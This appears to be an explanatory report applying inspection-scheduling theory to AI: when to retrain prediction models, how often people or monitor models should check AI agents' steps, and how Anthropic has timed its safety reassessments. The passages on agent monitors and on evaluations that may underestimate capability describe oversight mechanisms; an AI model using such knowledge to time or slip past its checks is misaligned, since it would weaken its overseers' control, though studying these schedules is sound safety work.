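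Measurement error can remove nearly all of the benefit of measuring wear. If each reading of a pipe's wear has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 mm, staff will replace some sound pipes and leave some badly worn ones in place. The lowest cost rises from $4,230 a year to about $5,000, almost the same as the cost of replacing every pipe at five years.

The last factor is how much pipes vary in the wear they can take before failing. In the extreme case, a pipe would be equally likely to fail during each further millimetre of wear, however much it had already lost. Measuring wear would then be pointless, because a badly worn pipe would be no closer to failure than a new one. AI evaluations have the last two problems, because scores vary from run to run and nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous.

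Owners can use both a calendar and a trigger to decide when to do maintenance. Kálosi, Kapodistria and Resing (2016), in *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, considered machines such as offshore wind turbines, where sensors monitor a part continuously but sending a crew is expensive. A crew comes on scheduled dates and whenever something else breaks. Replacing a worn part on an unscheduled visit costs more than on a scheduled one, but waiting for the scheduled visit risks a failure.

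They proved that if preventive replacement pays at all, the crew should always replace a worn part on a scheduled visit. On an unscheduled visit, it should do so only if the next scheduled visit is at least t* away, where

t* = ln[(μ₁·c_f − (μ₁ + μ₂)·c_s) / (μ₁·c_f − (μ₁ + μ₂)·c_u)] / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₂ is the rate at which a good part becomes worn, and μ₁ is the rate at which a worn part fails. The costs of a scheduled replacement, an unscheduled replacement and a failure are c_s, c_u and c_f.

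Suppose a part becomes worn after four years on average and fails a year later, and the three costs are $10,000, $20,000 and $100,000. Then t* is about 0.12 years, so the crew should replace a worn part unless the next scheduled visit is less than six or seven weeks away. The same reasoning could apply when something triggers an AI reassessment shortly before a scheduled one. Waiting for the scheduled date saves the cost of an extra reassessment, but only a short wait is worth the risk.

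### A randomised trial of screening intervals

These comparisons all come from calculations and simulations, and none of the studies randomly assigned real equipment to different schedules. Medical researchers have done this with people in WISDOM, an American breast screening trial. They randomly assigned 14,212 women aged 40 to 74 to a schedule based on individual risk and 14,160 to annual screening, according to HealthDay (2025). The risk assessment included nine genes linked to breast cancer and a score that combines the effects of many smaller genetic differences. NEJM Clinician reports that women with at least a 6% risk of breast cancer over five years had a scan every six months, alternating between mammography and MRI.

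The researchers tested whether the risk-based schedule was non-inferior to annual screening, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. They counted cancers found at stage IIB or later, when the tumour is large or has usually spread to nearby lymph nodes. The risk-based schedule met the test. PcMED Project's *RCT Results* reports 30 such cancers per 100,000 woman-years in the risk-based group and 48 in the annual group, over a median follow-up of 5.1 years.

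It is less clear that the individual approach was better. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025) reported that it can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. Fernandez was writing for the University of California, San Francisco, which coordinated the trial. But ReachMD's *WISDOM Trial* (2025) reported 21 such cancers under the individual approach and 31 under the other schedule. If the two schedules were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 40 fewer cancers per 100,000 woman-years to 4 more.

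The researchers had also hoped to reduce biopsies, but the risk-based group had about 99 more per 100,000 woman-years, though this difference could be due to chance. It had about 3,800 fewer mammograms per 100,000 woman-years, or about one fewer a year for every 26 women. As on the Queensland line, tailoring the schedule saved few inspections overall.

The results may not hold for everyone, since 77% of the women were non-Hispanic White, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. Five years is also short for a disease that can take longer to develop.

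For engineers, the trial is better evidence about scheduling inspections by hazard rate than by measured condition. A woman's genes indicate how likely she is to develop cancer, but not whether a tumour has started to grow. The risk-based schedule is like inspecting a fleet's most crack-prone aircraft more often, whereas the Queensland proposal sets each date from the damage already present. The women at highest risk had MRI scans as well as more frequent appointments, so the trial cannot separate the effect of better timing from that of a better test.

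## Prediction models in service: when to retrain

A prediction model loses accuracy in service even though nothing in it wears out. A bank that trains a model on last year's card payments teaches it what fraud looked like then. Thieves then change their methods and customers change what they buy, so new payments increasingly differ from the training data, a change engineers call data drift.

Prediction models are the AI systems most like equipment that wears out. They tend to make more errors as time passes since their last training. A bank that uses one to detect fraud can count these errors once it learns which payments were fraudulent. Retraining the model on recent data restores most of the lost accuracy, as a repair would. The bank can also measure how much retraining costs and how much it loses from each mistake.

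### Pricing a retraining in mistakes

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into periods, such as months. At the start of each period, the owner either retrains the model or keeps the old one, which then makes N predictions. If a retraining costs c and a mistake costs e, the cost ratio is

α = c/(e·N)

Suppose a retraining costs $5,000, a mistake costs $10 and the model makes 1,000 predictions a month. Then α is 0.5, which means that one retraining costs as much as getting half of a month's predictions wrong. A retraining that lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points pays for itself in five months. The owner wants to minimise

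α·(number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

If the error rate rose by a constant s per period after each retraining, the square-root rule for generators would apply. The extra error would average s·T/2 over an interval of T periods, so the best interval would be √(2·α/s). With α = 0.5 and a rise of one percentage point a month, that is ten months. Real error rates jump, level off and sometimes fall, so Regol and colleagues forecast them instead of assuming a steady rise.

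### Forecasting the accuracy of future models

To choose well, the owner needs to forecast how the current model will perform in later months, and how a model trained today or in three months would perform. The forecast uses a record of earlier error rates, each from a model trained in one period and tested on data from another. Regol and colleagues had only 21 entries, from seven periods, so they fitted a simple linear regression. Its inputs are the training date, the test date, the gap between them, and how much the average of the data changed between the two latest periods.

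Each forecast is a Beta distribution over the range from 0 to 1 rather than a single number. The owner uses these distributions to simulate the total cost of the remaining periods if it retrains now and if it keeps the current model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of cost is lower with retraining. Comparing medians instead gave slightly worse results on five of six datasets. The owner refits the regression as new results arrive.

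Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many retrainings are worth considering. Let L be the most that training data one period newer can change the error rate. Over H periods, the cheapest plan has at most

H − √(α/L)

retrainings. If a plan already has r retrainings, another can help for at most H − r periods, with data at most H − r periods newer. It therefore saves no more than L·(H − r)², and it does not pay once this is less than α.

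With eight periods, L = 0.02 and α = 0.5, the limit is three retrainings. If α is above 0.98, the owner should not retrain at all. The limit can be loose. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, but an owner with perfect foresight would not have retrained when α was above about 0.5. The owner also has to estimate L. The researchers used the largest change they saw in the dataset.

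### Results on seven datasets

The researchers tested the method on Australian electricity prices, flight delays, wildlife photographs, Yelp reviews, computer game reviews and two artificial datasets. Each test covered eight periods, and α ranged from zero to the point where retraining would not be worthwhile even with perfect foresight.

They compared it with drift alarms, which prompt retraining when the data or the errors change significantly. One such alarm, ADWIN, compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent data and signals when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. They also compared it with CARA, a method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that weighs the cost of retraining against the loss from keeping an old model. One version of CARA uses earlier data to choose a fixed retraining schedule.

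The table shows how much more each approach cost than perfect foresight, averaged over the range of α:

| Dataset | Regol and colleagues | CARA | Fixed schedule | ADWIN (stricter setting) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity prices | 6% | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Flight delays | 3% | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Yelp reviews | 1% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Game critiques | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
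| Artificial, inputs shift | 3% | 3% | 26% | 22% |
| Artificial, correct answers shift | 7% | 16% | 28% | 20% |

The forecasting method had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, though the choice of method made little difference on the reviews and critiques. The ADWIN alarm usually did slightly better than the fixed schedule, but another alarm, KSWIN, had a cost 61% higher than perfect foresight on electricity prices.

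Alarms are triggered without regard to the cost of retraining. On electricity prices, ADWIN retrained once per test on average, whether the cost of each retraining (α) was 0.9 or 0.1. With perfect foresight, the owner would have retrained 0 times at α = 0.9 and 5.6 times at α = 0.1. The forecasting method retrained 0.1 and 2.5 times, so it adjusted to the cost but retrained too rarely at α = 0.1, where its total cost was 2.24. Retraining in all eight periods would have cost 0.8 plus the errors. If accuracy had then matched the 83% achieved with perfect foresight, the total would have been about 2.16, so retraining every period might have done slightly better than the forecasting method.

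Regol and colleagues report that only a large error in estimating α raised the cost by more than 1%. However, they tested this on the game critiques, where every approach in the table came within 3% of perfect foresight, so a bad estimate could hardly have raised the cost much.

### Fixed schedules and drift alarms

Other comparisons of schedules and alarms disagree about which is better. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy could retrain a model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began, for artificial data and models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

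| Type of drift | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Gradual | 71% | 61% | 55% |
| Switching back and forth | 56% | 60% | 58% |

The fixed schedule clearly outperformed the alarms under abrupt and gradual drift, while the alarms' lead in the last row could be due to chance. The error threshold used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. A slow decline rarely produced a sharp enough contrast to trigger ADWIN.

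These results depend partly on the cap. A company that had used up its retrainings on false alarms would probably pay for one more when its model failed. With the error threshold, long training times raised accuracy from 49% to 72% after abrupt drift, because no new retraining could start while one was under way, which left some retrainings for later. For models that learned a little from every new example, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of practical importance.

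How heavily retraining is weighted against mistakes also matters. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) ranked six policies on 13 data streams, with 1 as the best rank. When one retraining was weighted the same as one mistake, the fixed schedule had an average rank of 1.77 and the drift alarm 2.15. When it was weighted the same as 200 mistakes, the alarm did better, with an average rank of 3.15 against 4.00 for the schedule. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but the reversal makes sense because a fixed schedule retrains the model whether or not anything has changed.

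Retraining does not always restore a model's performance. If a faulty sensor has corrupted the new data, the retrained model may be worse than the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues tested each new model on a fifth of incoming cases before giving it the rest. When retraining required few resources, adding this check to the alarm policy lowered net benefit on 11 of the 13 streams, because it rejected many models that would have been improvements.

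Attackers keep modifying their malware, so detection models face changing data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) found that models retrained on an alarm were nearly as accurate as those retrained at regular intervals and needed far fewer retrainings. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) reported a cost saving of about 73% over yearly retraining for a loan default model, with slightly less accurate predictions. But Rahman and Tabassum chose their thresholds using drift measurements from the same nine years, which a lender could not have done in advance.

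An alarm that saves money by avoiding retraining when drift is harmless may still respond poorly when drift is harmful. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an alarm-based policy did not retrain the model after a change of language that barely affected it, whereas a fixed schedule retrained it three times. When drift did damage the model, the alarm-based policy reacted "late and little".

### A trigger derived from costs

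*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) derives a trigger for retraining from the costs of retraining and of waiting. In Bayesian statistics, each new observation immediately updates the model, so it never becomes stale. Most companies cannot afford to update a large model that way, so they freeze it and retrain it now and then. Katz uses the term "learning debt" for the gap between the frozen model and one that had learned from all the data so far.

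Companies can rarely calculate this gap, but they can estimate it by checking how well the model predicts recent outcomes, or by training a small model on the last few weeks of data and comparing the two models. If the small model does much better, conditions have probably changed since the original was trained. If both do badly, the data may be faulty.

Let p be the probability that the world has changed, C the cost of retraining, and B the loss from keeping the old model if it has. Keeping the model costs p·B on average, so the company should retrain when

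p > C/B

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. If the model would otherwise stay stale for ten days, B is $5,000 and the company should retrain once p exceeds 20%. If it would stay stale for less than two days, retraining is never worthwhile. The control limit for a corroding pipe was also calculated from costs, but it applied to measured wear rather than to a probability.

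Katz advises companies to assume a higher chance of change around events such as product launches. Suppose a company puts that chance at 1% in an ordinary week and 5% just after a rival's launch, then sees a run of errors that is ten times as likely if the world has changed as if it has not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of change rises to 9% in the ordinary week and 34% after the launch, so the same errors justify retraining only after the launch.

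The formula leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. Under the formula, the company should retrain at once if p is 25%, even though waiting a day would cost only $125 on average and the extra data might show that the $1,000 retraining is unnecessary. Katz illustrates the approach with invented examples and does not test it on real data.

Katz also says that the approach requires agreement on how much harm a stale model does, enough history to establish normal variation, and a warning signal that takes fewer resources than retraining. It has little to offer for models that update almost continuously. A safety reassessment of a leading AI model often fails to meet the three requirements, because people disagree about how serious the possible harms are, each model has a short history, and there may be no good warning sign short of running the safety tests.

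### When correct answers arrive late

Most drift alarms monitor whether predictions were right, according to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021). They therefore need labels, the correct answers for past cases. A bank may take weeks to confirm that a payment was fraudulent (Prati and de Faria, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). The wait can be far longer for models that predict which software changes contain defects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites discovery delays from one day to over 11 years, with medians typically around 90 days or less.

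Suppose that fraud patterns change suddenly about once a year, and that a stale model then loses a bank $500 a day. Each retraining fully restores the model and costs $1,000, which includes paying investigators to label a sample of recent payments. By the square-root rule, the best fixed schedule is to retrain every 38 days.

The alternative is an alarm based on customers' fraud reports. It needs five days of reports to detect a change, and it causes two unnecessary retrainings a year.

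| Policy | Retraining, per year | Losses from a stale model, per year | Total, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain every 38 days | $9,550 | $9,550 | $19,100 |
| Alarm, reports arrive at once | $3,000 | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Alarm, reports arrive 45 days late | $3,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 |

When reports arrive promptly, retraining on an alarm costs less than a third as much as retraining on a schedule. When reports take 45 days, the alarm leads the bank to retrain 50 days after the change, and the schedule is cheaper. The two policies cost the same when the alarm takes about 32 days to go off.

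The schedule costs less than the alarm only because investigators supply fresh labels. If scheduled retrainings also had to rely on customers' reports, the bank would wait 50 days for usable data and then another 19 on average for the next retraining. The total cost would be about $44,100, so the alarm would be cheaper again. The bank might do better still by having investigators label a few payments every week and running the alarm on those.

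Late labels delay retraining as well as the alarm. In Sadeghian and colleagues' tests, labels arrived 800 cases late, and their own policy required 1,890 labelled cases from after the change before it would retrain. The model therefore could not be retrained until about 2,690 cases after the change, however quickly the alarm went off. Until enough labels arrived, the policy kept the old model in service and alerted a person.

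The harm from the delay varies. In *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), longer delays hardly affected performance on two datasets but reduced it on three others. The number of drift alarms did not predict on which datasets performance would drop.

Some alarms avoid the wait by monitoring only the model's inputs. The malware alarms worked this way. In Katz's travel example, a model assumes that 60% of bookings will arrive at least 30 days before the stay, but travellers start booking later and only 40% do. The change shows up in the booking dates weeks before the final totals are in.

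A change in the inputs may not matter, though. In one fraud dataset that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 input variables had shifted significantly, but the model did not consistently get worse. An input alarm can also miss a change that matters. If thieves learn to make payments that look exactly like ordinary shopping, the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change.

Monitoring a model's error rate can set off a false alarm even when labels arrive promptly. Suppose a model catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If fraud rises from 1% of payments to 5%, the model's error rate rises by a third, from 1.09% to 1.45%, even though it recognises each kind of payment as well as before. Prati and de Faria therefore track false negatives and false positives separately.

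### Harms that nobody has labelled

Some labels never arrive. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a cardholder never notices a small theft, the bank records the payment as legitimate, and retraining on that record teaches the model to let similar thefts through.

Retraining corrects a kind of error the owner has already defined and can count. A safety reassessment also has to look for harms that may never have occurred, which have no labels and will not show up as a drop in accuracy.

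Retraining can restore a model's accuracy without restoring the safety claims made about it. A bank can check a retrained fraud model by comparing its mistakes with the old model's. But training a language model further to remove one fault may change other behaviour, so the developer has to repeat safety tests that the model had already passed.

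## Long AI agent tasks: when to check the work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own in many steps, such as clicking buttons, searching files or running programs. If an agent planning a trip selects 9 July instead of 4 July, it may go on to book the taxi and the restaurant for the wrong day too. Someone who checks right after the agent chooses the date loses a few seconds, while someone who checks only at the end has to find the mistake and wait for the agent to redo everything after it. But checking every step takes so much attention that the person might as well book the trip themselves.

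The inspection models apply to long agent tasks, with time measured in steps instead of months. The hazard rate is the chance that the next step goes wrong, and each inspection takes a person's time. Researchers can also test these models experimentally, which is hard to do with bridges. They can run the same task hundreds of times, plant a mistake at a chosen step, and compare inspection schedules within days.

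### How many steps between checks

Programmers faced a similar problem with long computations, which lose unsaved work if the computer crashes. Saving takes time, so they had to decide how often to do it. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), Young showed in 1974 that the best interval is √(2·T_f·T_s), where T_f is the average time between failures and T_s is the time a save takes. If the computer fails once a day and a save takes three minutes, the program should save about every 93 minutes. This is the square-root rule for generators, with lost computing time as the only thing to minimize.

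A crash is obvious at once, whereas an agent that has made a mistake usually carries on. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, therefore assume that nobody notices an error until the next check, and that the agent then redoes every step since the last one. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let c be the cost of a check, measured in steps. A segment of k steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average, and each attempt costs k + c. For a task of n steps, the total is

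(n/k)·(k + c)/(1 − ε)ᵏ

If errors are rare and checks take little work, this is lowest when k is about √(c/ε). Young's formula has an additional factor of 2 because a crash loses half an interval's work on average, while a failed check loses the whole segment.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using a 16-step chain of arithmetic in which the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. They predicted that, of the spacings they tried, the best would be 4, 8 and 16 steps for checks that took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, respectively, and the results matched. With one-step checks, checking every four steps brought the total work to the equivalent of 24 steps. By the formula, the total would be 34 with a check after every step and 38 with a check only at the end. The checking program never made a mistake, so the test did not cover imperfect inspections like those of the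 infusion pumps.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of time however many steps it covers. If checking ten steps takes ten times as long as checking one, waiting saves no time, and the best plan is to check every step. Longer gaps between checks make sense only if part of that time is fixed, such as the time a person needs to put down other work and remember what the agent was doing.

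### When a person should look

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, took their approach from reliability engineering, citing inspection models for railway track, drains and factories. They counted the user's time instead of money. First, they watched eight people supervise three commercial agents, and seven of them disliked waiting until the end to check the work. Most participants looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

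The researchers' model adds up the time for each part of this routine. The researchers assume that any mistake makes all later work wrong, and that a user who finds a problem has to search only the steps since the last successful check. A computer works backwards from the end of the task and finds, for each step, the next checking point that minimises the expected time from that step onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds for each of eight steps and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks the work only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 8, the check after step 4 takes up the user's time without saving the agent any work.

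For a 16-step image-editing task, the model's schedule has a check after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right. At 99%, it has only one check, at the end. If some steps are less reliable than others, the schedule has more of the checks there.

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The researchers put the same kind of mistake at the same point in both versions and varied the order. They based the mistakes on real agents' failures and assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, depending on the task. At those rates, about a third of tasks would finish without a mistake.

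The model's schedule reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. Users spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about. The benefit depended on where the mistake was:

| Position of the mistake | Change in total time |
| --- | --- |
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Several said they felt lost when they had to search a whole task for a mistake.

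The average saving applies to tasks that go wrong, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained a planted mistake. When an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only add time. Agents have also become more reliable since these figures were measured. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra solved all 16 linked maths problems in 64 of 70 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 99.4% per problem. At that rate, a task would need to be much longer before intermediate checks were worth a person's time.

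The participants did not try any other intermediate schedule, such as a single check halfway through. But in simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly better than placing the same average number of checks at random. Choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than timing them exactly.

### A gap that grows and resets

A fixed schedule gives an agent that is doing well as many checks as one that is stuck. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested fixed schedules on agents that fix software bugs. They divided 300 tasks into those an agent could solve alone and those it could not, and had a second AI model check the work and give advice at intervals of 3 to 15 steps. On the tasks the agent could not solve alone, the success rate fell from 24% with checks every three steps to 14% with checks every 15. On the others, it stayed at 88% or above at every interval.

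Their system, Cadence, therefore adjusts the gap between checks as the agent works, much as the Queensland proposal used track readings to set the next inspection date. The first check comes at step 5. If the checking model finds the work healthy or only slightly off course, it gives the agent advice, and the next gap is two steps longer, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds a serious problem, such as the agent repeating a failed approach, Cadence discards the step the agent was about to take, tells the agent to try something else, and resets the gap to five steps.

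An agent that is doing well has checks at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32, with gaps of 7, 9 and 11 steps. If the check at step 32 finds a serious problem, the next check is at step 37. If the agent has recovered by then, the following check is at step 44. This schedule has six checks by step 44, while a fixed five-step schedule would have had eight.

An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17.0% of the 300 tasks without a monitor and 42.3% with Cadence. Average token use fell from 1.42 million to 1.03 million per task, including the checks. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) With a different agent program, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 39.7%, but token use rose by half.

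Most of this improvement did not come from the changing gap. The researchers also ran Cadence with fixed gaps, keeping everything else the same:

| Schedule | Checks per task | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 3 steps | 12.5 | 45.7% | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 8.0 | 42.0% | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 5.1 | 33.3% | 1.03 million |
| Gap that grows and resets | 5.9 | 42.3% | 1.03 million |

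With a changing gap between checks, the agent solved as many tasks as it did with a check every five steps, using about a quarter fewer checks and 15% fewer tokens. It solved ten more tasks when checked every three steps, though that difference could be due to chance. Varying the gap therefore mainly saves money. With a simpler monitor that gave advice every five steps but could not discard a step, the agent solved 34.0% of tasks, so how the monitor responded to problems mattered more than the changing gap.

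The checks also gave the agent help from a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whereas inspecting a generator provides no such help. When the agent used the stronger GPT-5-mini, Cadence raised its success rate only from 48.3% to 53.0% and increased token use by about a third.

The success rate fell to 37.0% when the rule added four steps after a healthy check instead of two, and to 34.0% when it added six. With 300 tasks, a gap of about five percentage points between two settings could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish which settings are best.

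Wang and colleagues also examined 284 failures. The timing of the checks was the main cause in only 8% of them, and in all of those the agent finished before the first check. In half of the failures, the checking model misdiagnosed the bug or gave poor advice. In most of the rest, it gave good advice that the agent did not fully carry out.

### What a final result reveals about early steps

When tasks are long, it is impractical to skip the intermediate checks and work out from the final results which steps tend to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The task succeeds 0.6% of the time if the first step is right, and never if it is wrong. Almost every result is a failure either way, so the owner would need hundreds of results to notice the difference.

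Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a general version of this. Take a chain of H steps, and suppose that someone wants to know from final results alone whether step t tends to be done well or badly. Let Δ² measure how different the two possibilities look immediately after step t. Each later step blurs the difference, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can sometimes recover. Let η, a number below 1, be the largest share of the difference that survives each step. After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t)·Δ² is left. The number of final results needed is then

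n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t)·Δ²)

Here ε is the acceptable chance of error, adding together the chances of wrongly blaming a good step and of wrongly clearing a bad one. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the minimum grows as follows:

| Steps between the one in question and the result | Final results needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 50 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 305,000 |

Solving the formula for distance gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance over which a given number of results can be informative. In Emadi's example, a million results can be informative up to about 110 steps back if η is 0.9, but only 32 steps back if η is 0.7.

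An intermediate check helps because the difference has to last only until that check. The hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap, so even spacing is best if every step blurs the difference equally. Four evenly spaced checks divide 100 steps into gaps of 20, which reduces the minimum number of results for the hardest step from 305,000 to 67. With checks at steps 60, 70, 80 and 90 instead, the first gap would be 60 steps and the minimum about 4,500.

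If some steps blur the difference more than others, the owner should add up ln(1/η) step by step and place each check just before the total exceeds a limit set by the number of results available. This puts checks closer together where information is lost fastest. On a simulated 20-step chain with three checks, even spacing had a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than schedules with early, late or random checks. However, the simulated chain was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and Emadi leaves estimating η and Δ² from data to future work.

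The bound applies to people who see only whether each task succeeded. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could open the record of each step and find the mistake in a single run, which is a good reason to keep such records.

### From minutes to months

An AI developer could borrow the method of planting mistakes by giving its reassessment team versions of a model with known faults and counting how many the team finds. This would directly estimate the detection probability, at least for faults like the planted ones. The copper works could not get that estimate from its records.

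Estimates of failure rates are harder to carry over, even from short tasks to long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an 80% chance would become 64%. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same data even if the rate within each task were constant or rising.

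Zhao also had a small model, Qwen3-8B, do the same 24 arithmetic steps as a complete task and as the first half of a 48-step task. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, which means its average error rate on those steps rose from about 0.6% to 1.4% per step. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions probably explain most of the difference. By the square-root rule, someone who scheduled checks on the long task using the error rate from the short one would space them about one and a half times as far apart as they should be.

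Extending these results from minutes to months requires much stronger assumptions. In these experiments, the correct answer is known, the agent can redo its work, and each run starts from the same point. A late check wastes some minutes and tokens. A company that discovers after four months that a safety claim was false may be able to fix the model, but it can't undo harm to customers.

Cadence's rule would also be hard to tune when checks are months apart. Wang and colleagues' main test included about 1,800 checks, too few to determine how fast the gap between checks should grow. A company that reassesses a model every six months does only ten reassessments in five years. It could still lengthen the gap by two months after each clean result, but Cadence's healthy checks are of an agent still working on the same task. Between reassessments, the developer may retrain the model or give it new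 tools, and a clean result from before such a change is a weak reason to wait longer.

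## Anthropic's reassessment rules, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed the timing of its safety reassessments several times since 2023 and has published reasons for most of the changes. The rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy contains no hazard rates and assigns no monetary value to harm, so Anthropic set its intervals by judgement and revised them after trying them out.

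### From three months to six

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of compliance with the policy and reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, meaning the prompting, training and tools that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that the delay had improved the evaluations and posed minimal risk.

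A delay of three days hardly matters in the inspection models. If every round ran three days late, a fault would go undetected for a day and a half longer on average. Nuclear plants are usually allowed to run tests late by up to 25% of the interval, so they could have run a quarterly test about three weeks late.

Anthropic doubled the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", though it could have given itself a similar allowance instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) adds in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

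The review contains some evidence that the quality of evaluations was a problem. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable in testing than it will be for users who know them. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It did not say that the schedule had caused these gaps, and a team given six months could also leave out a standard technique.

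### What would justify a longer interval

Two of the formulas for standby generators show when reassessing every six months would be better than every three. Both calculations are only illustrations, because nobody has measured their inputs for an AI model.

Under the square-root rule, the best interval is proportional to the square root of a ratio, the cost of an assessment divided by the product of the hazard rate and the harm from an undetected fault. For the best interval to have doubled from three months in 2023 to six months in 2024, that ratio must have quadrupled. If the hazard rate and the harm were unchanged, an assessment would have to cost four times as much. If the hazard rate had doubled as models became more capable, it would have to cost eight times as much.

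Six months could still be better than three without being the best interval. If the ratio had only doubled, the best interval would be about 4.2 months, and three and six months would each cost 6% more than that. If it had more than doubled, six months would be cheaper than three. Three months may also have been too short from the start. The cost of an assessment includes the work that staff would otherwise have done, and Anthropic complained that evaluations left too little time for improving the methods. A company that overlooked this cost at first would have chosen too short an interval.

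Anthropic's main reason for moving from three months to six was that less rushed tests are better, and the square-root rule leaves this out. The exposure formula, T·(1/r − 1/2), accounts for test quality through the detection probability r. With perfect tests every six months, a fault goes unnoticed for three months on average. Tests every three months give the same average when 3·(1/r − 1/2) = 3, or r = 2/3. Even if the slower tests miss nothing, the longer interval therefore reduces exposure only if the rushed tests caught fewer than two thirds of faults.

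If the slower tests are imperfect too, the rushed ones must have been worse still:

| Share of faults that rushed tests catch | Exposure with rushed tests every 3 months | Share that tests every 6 months must catch to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 8.5 months | 52% |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 80% |
| 60% | 3.5 months | 92% |
| 67% | 3 months | 100% |
| 80% | 2.3 months | cannot match it |

The formula treats each test as independent, but a team that never lets the model reason step by step will miss the same abilities every quarter. Suppose rushed tests always catch the same 90% of faults and miss the other 10%, while slower tests catch everything. The slower schedule has the lower exposure if the faults that rushed tests miss would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 16 months. Anthropic's case for slower tests is therefore strongest if rushed staff left out whole techniques, and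 weaker if rushing only made their results less reliable.

### Triggers based on computation and the calendar

By May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic had a two-stage procedure. Staff first made a preliminary check of each new model, and of existing models as needed. They did a full assessment only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one.

A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and Anthropic estimated it from automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, such as coding and science. A fourfold rise means the new model does as well on these tests as the old one would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the option of replacing it.

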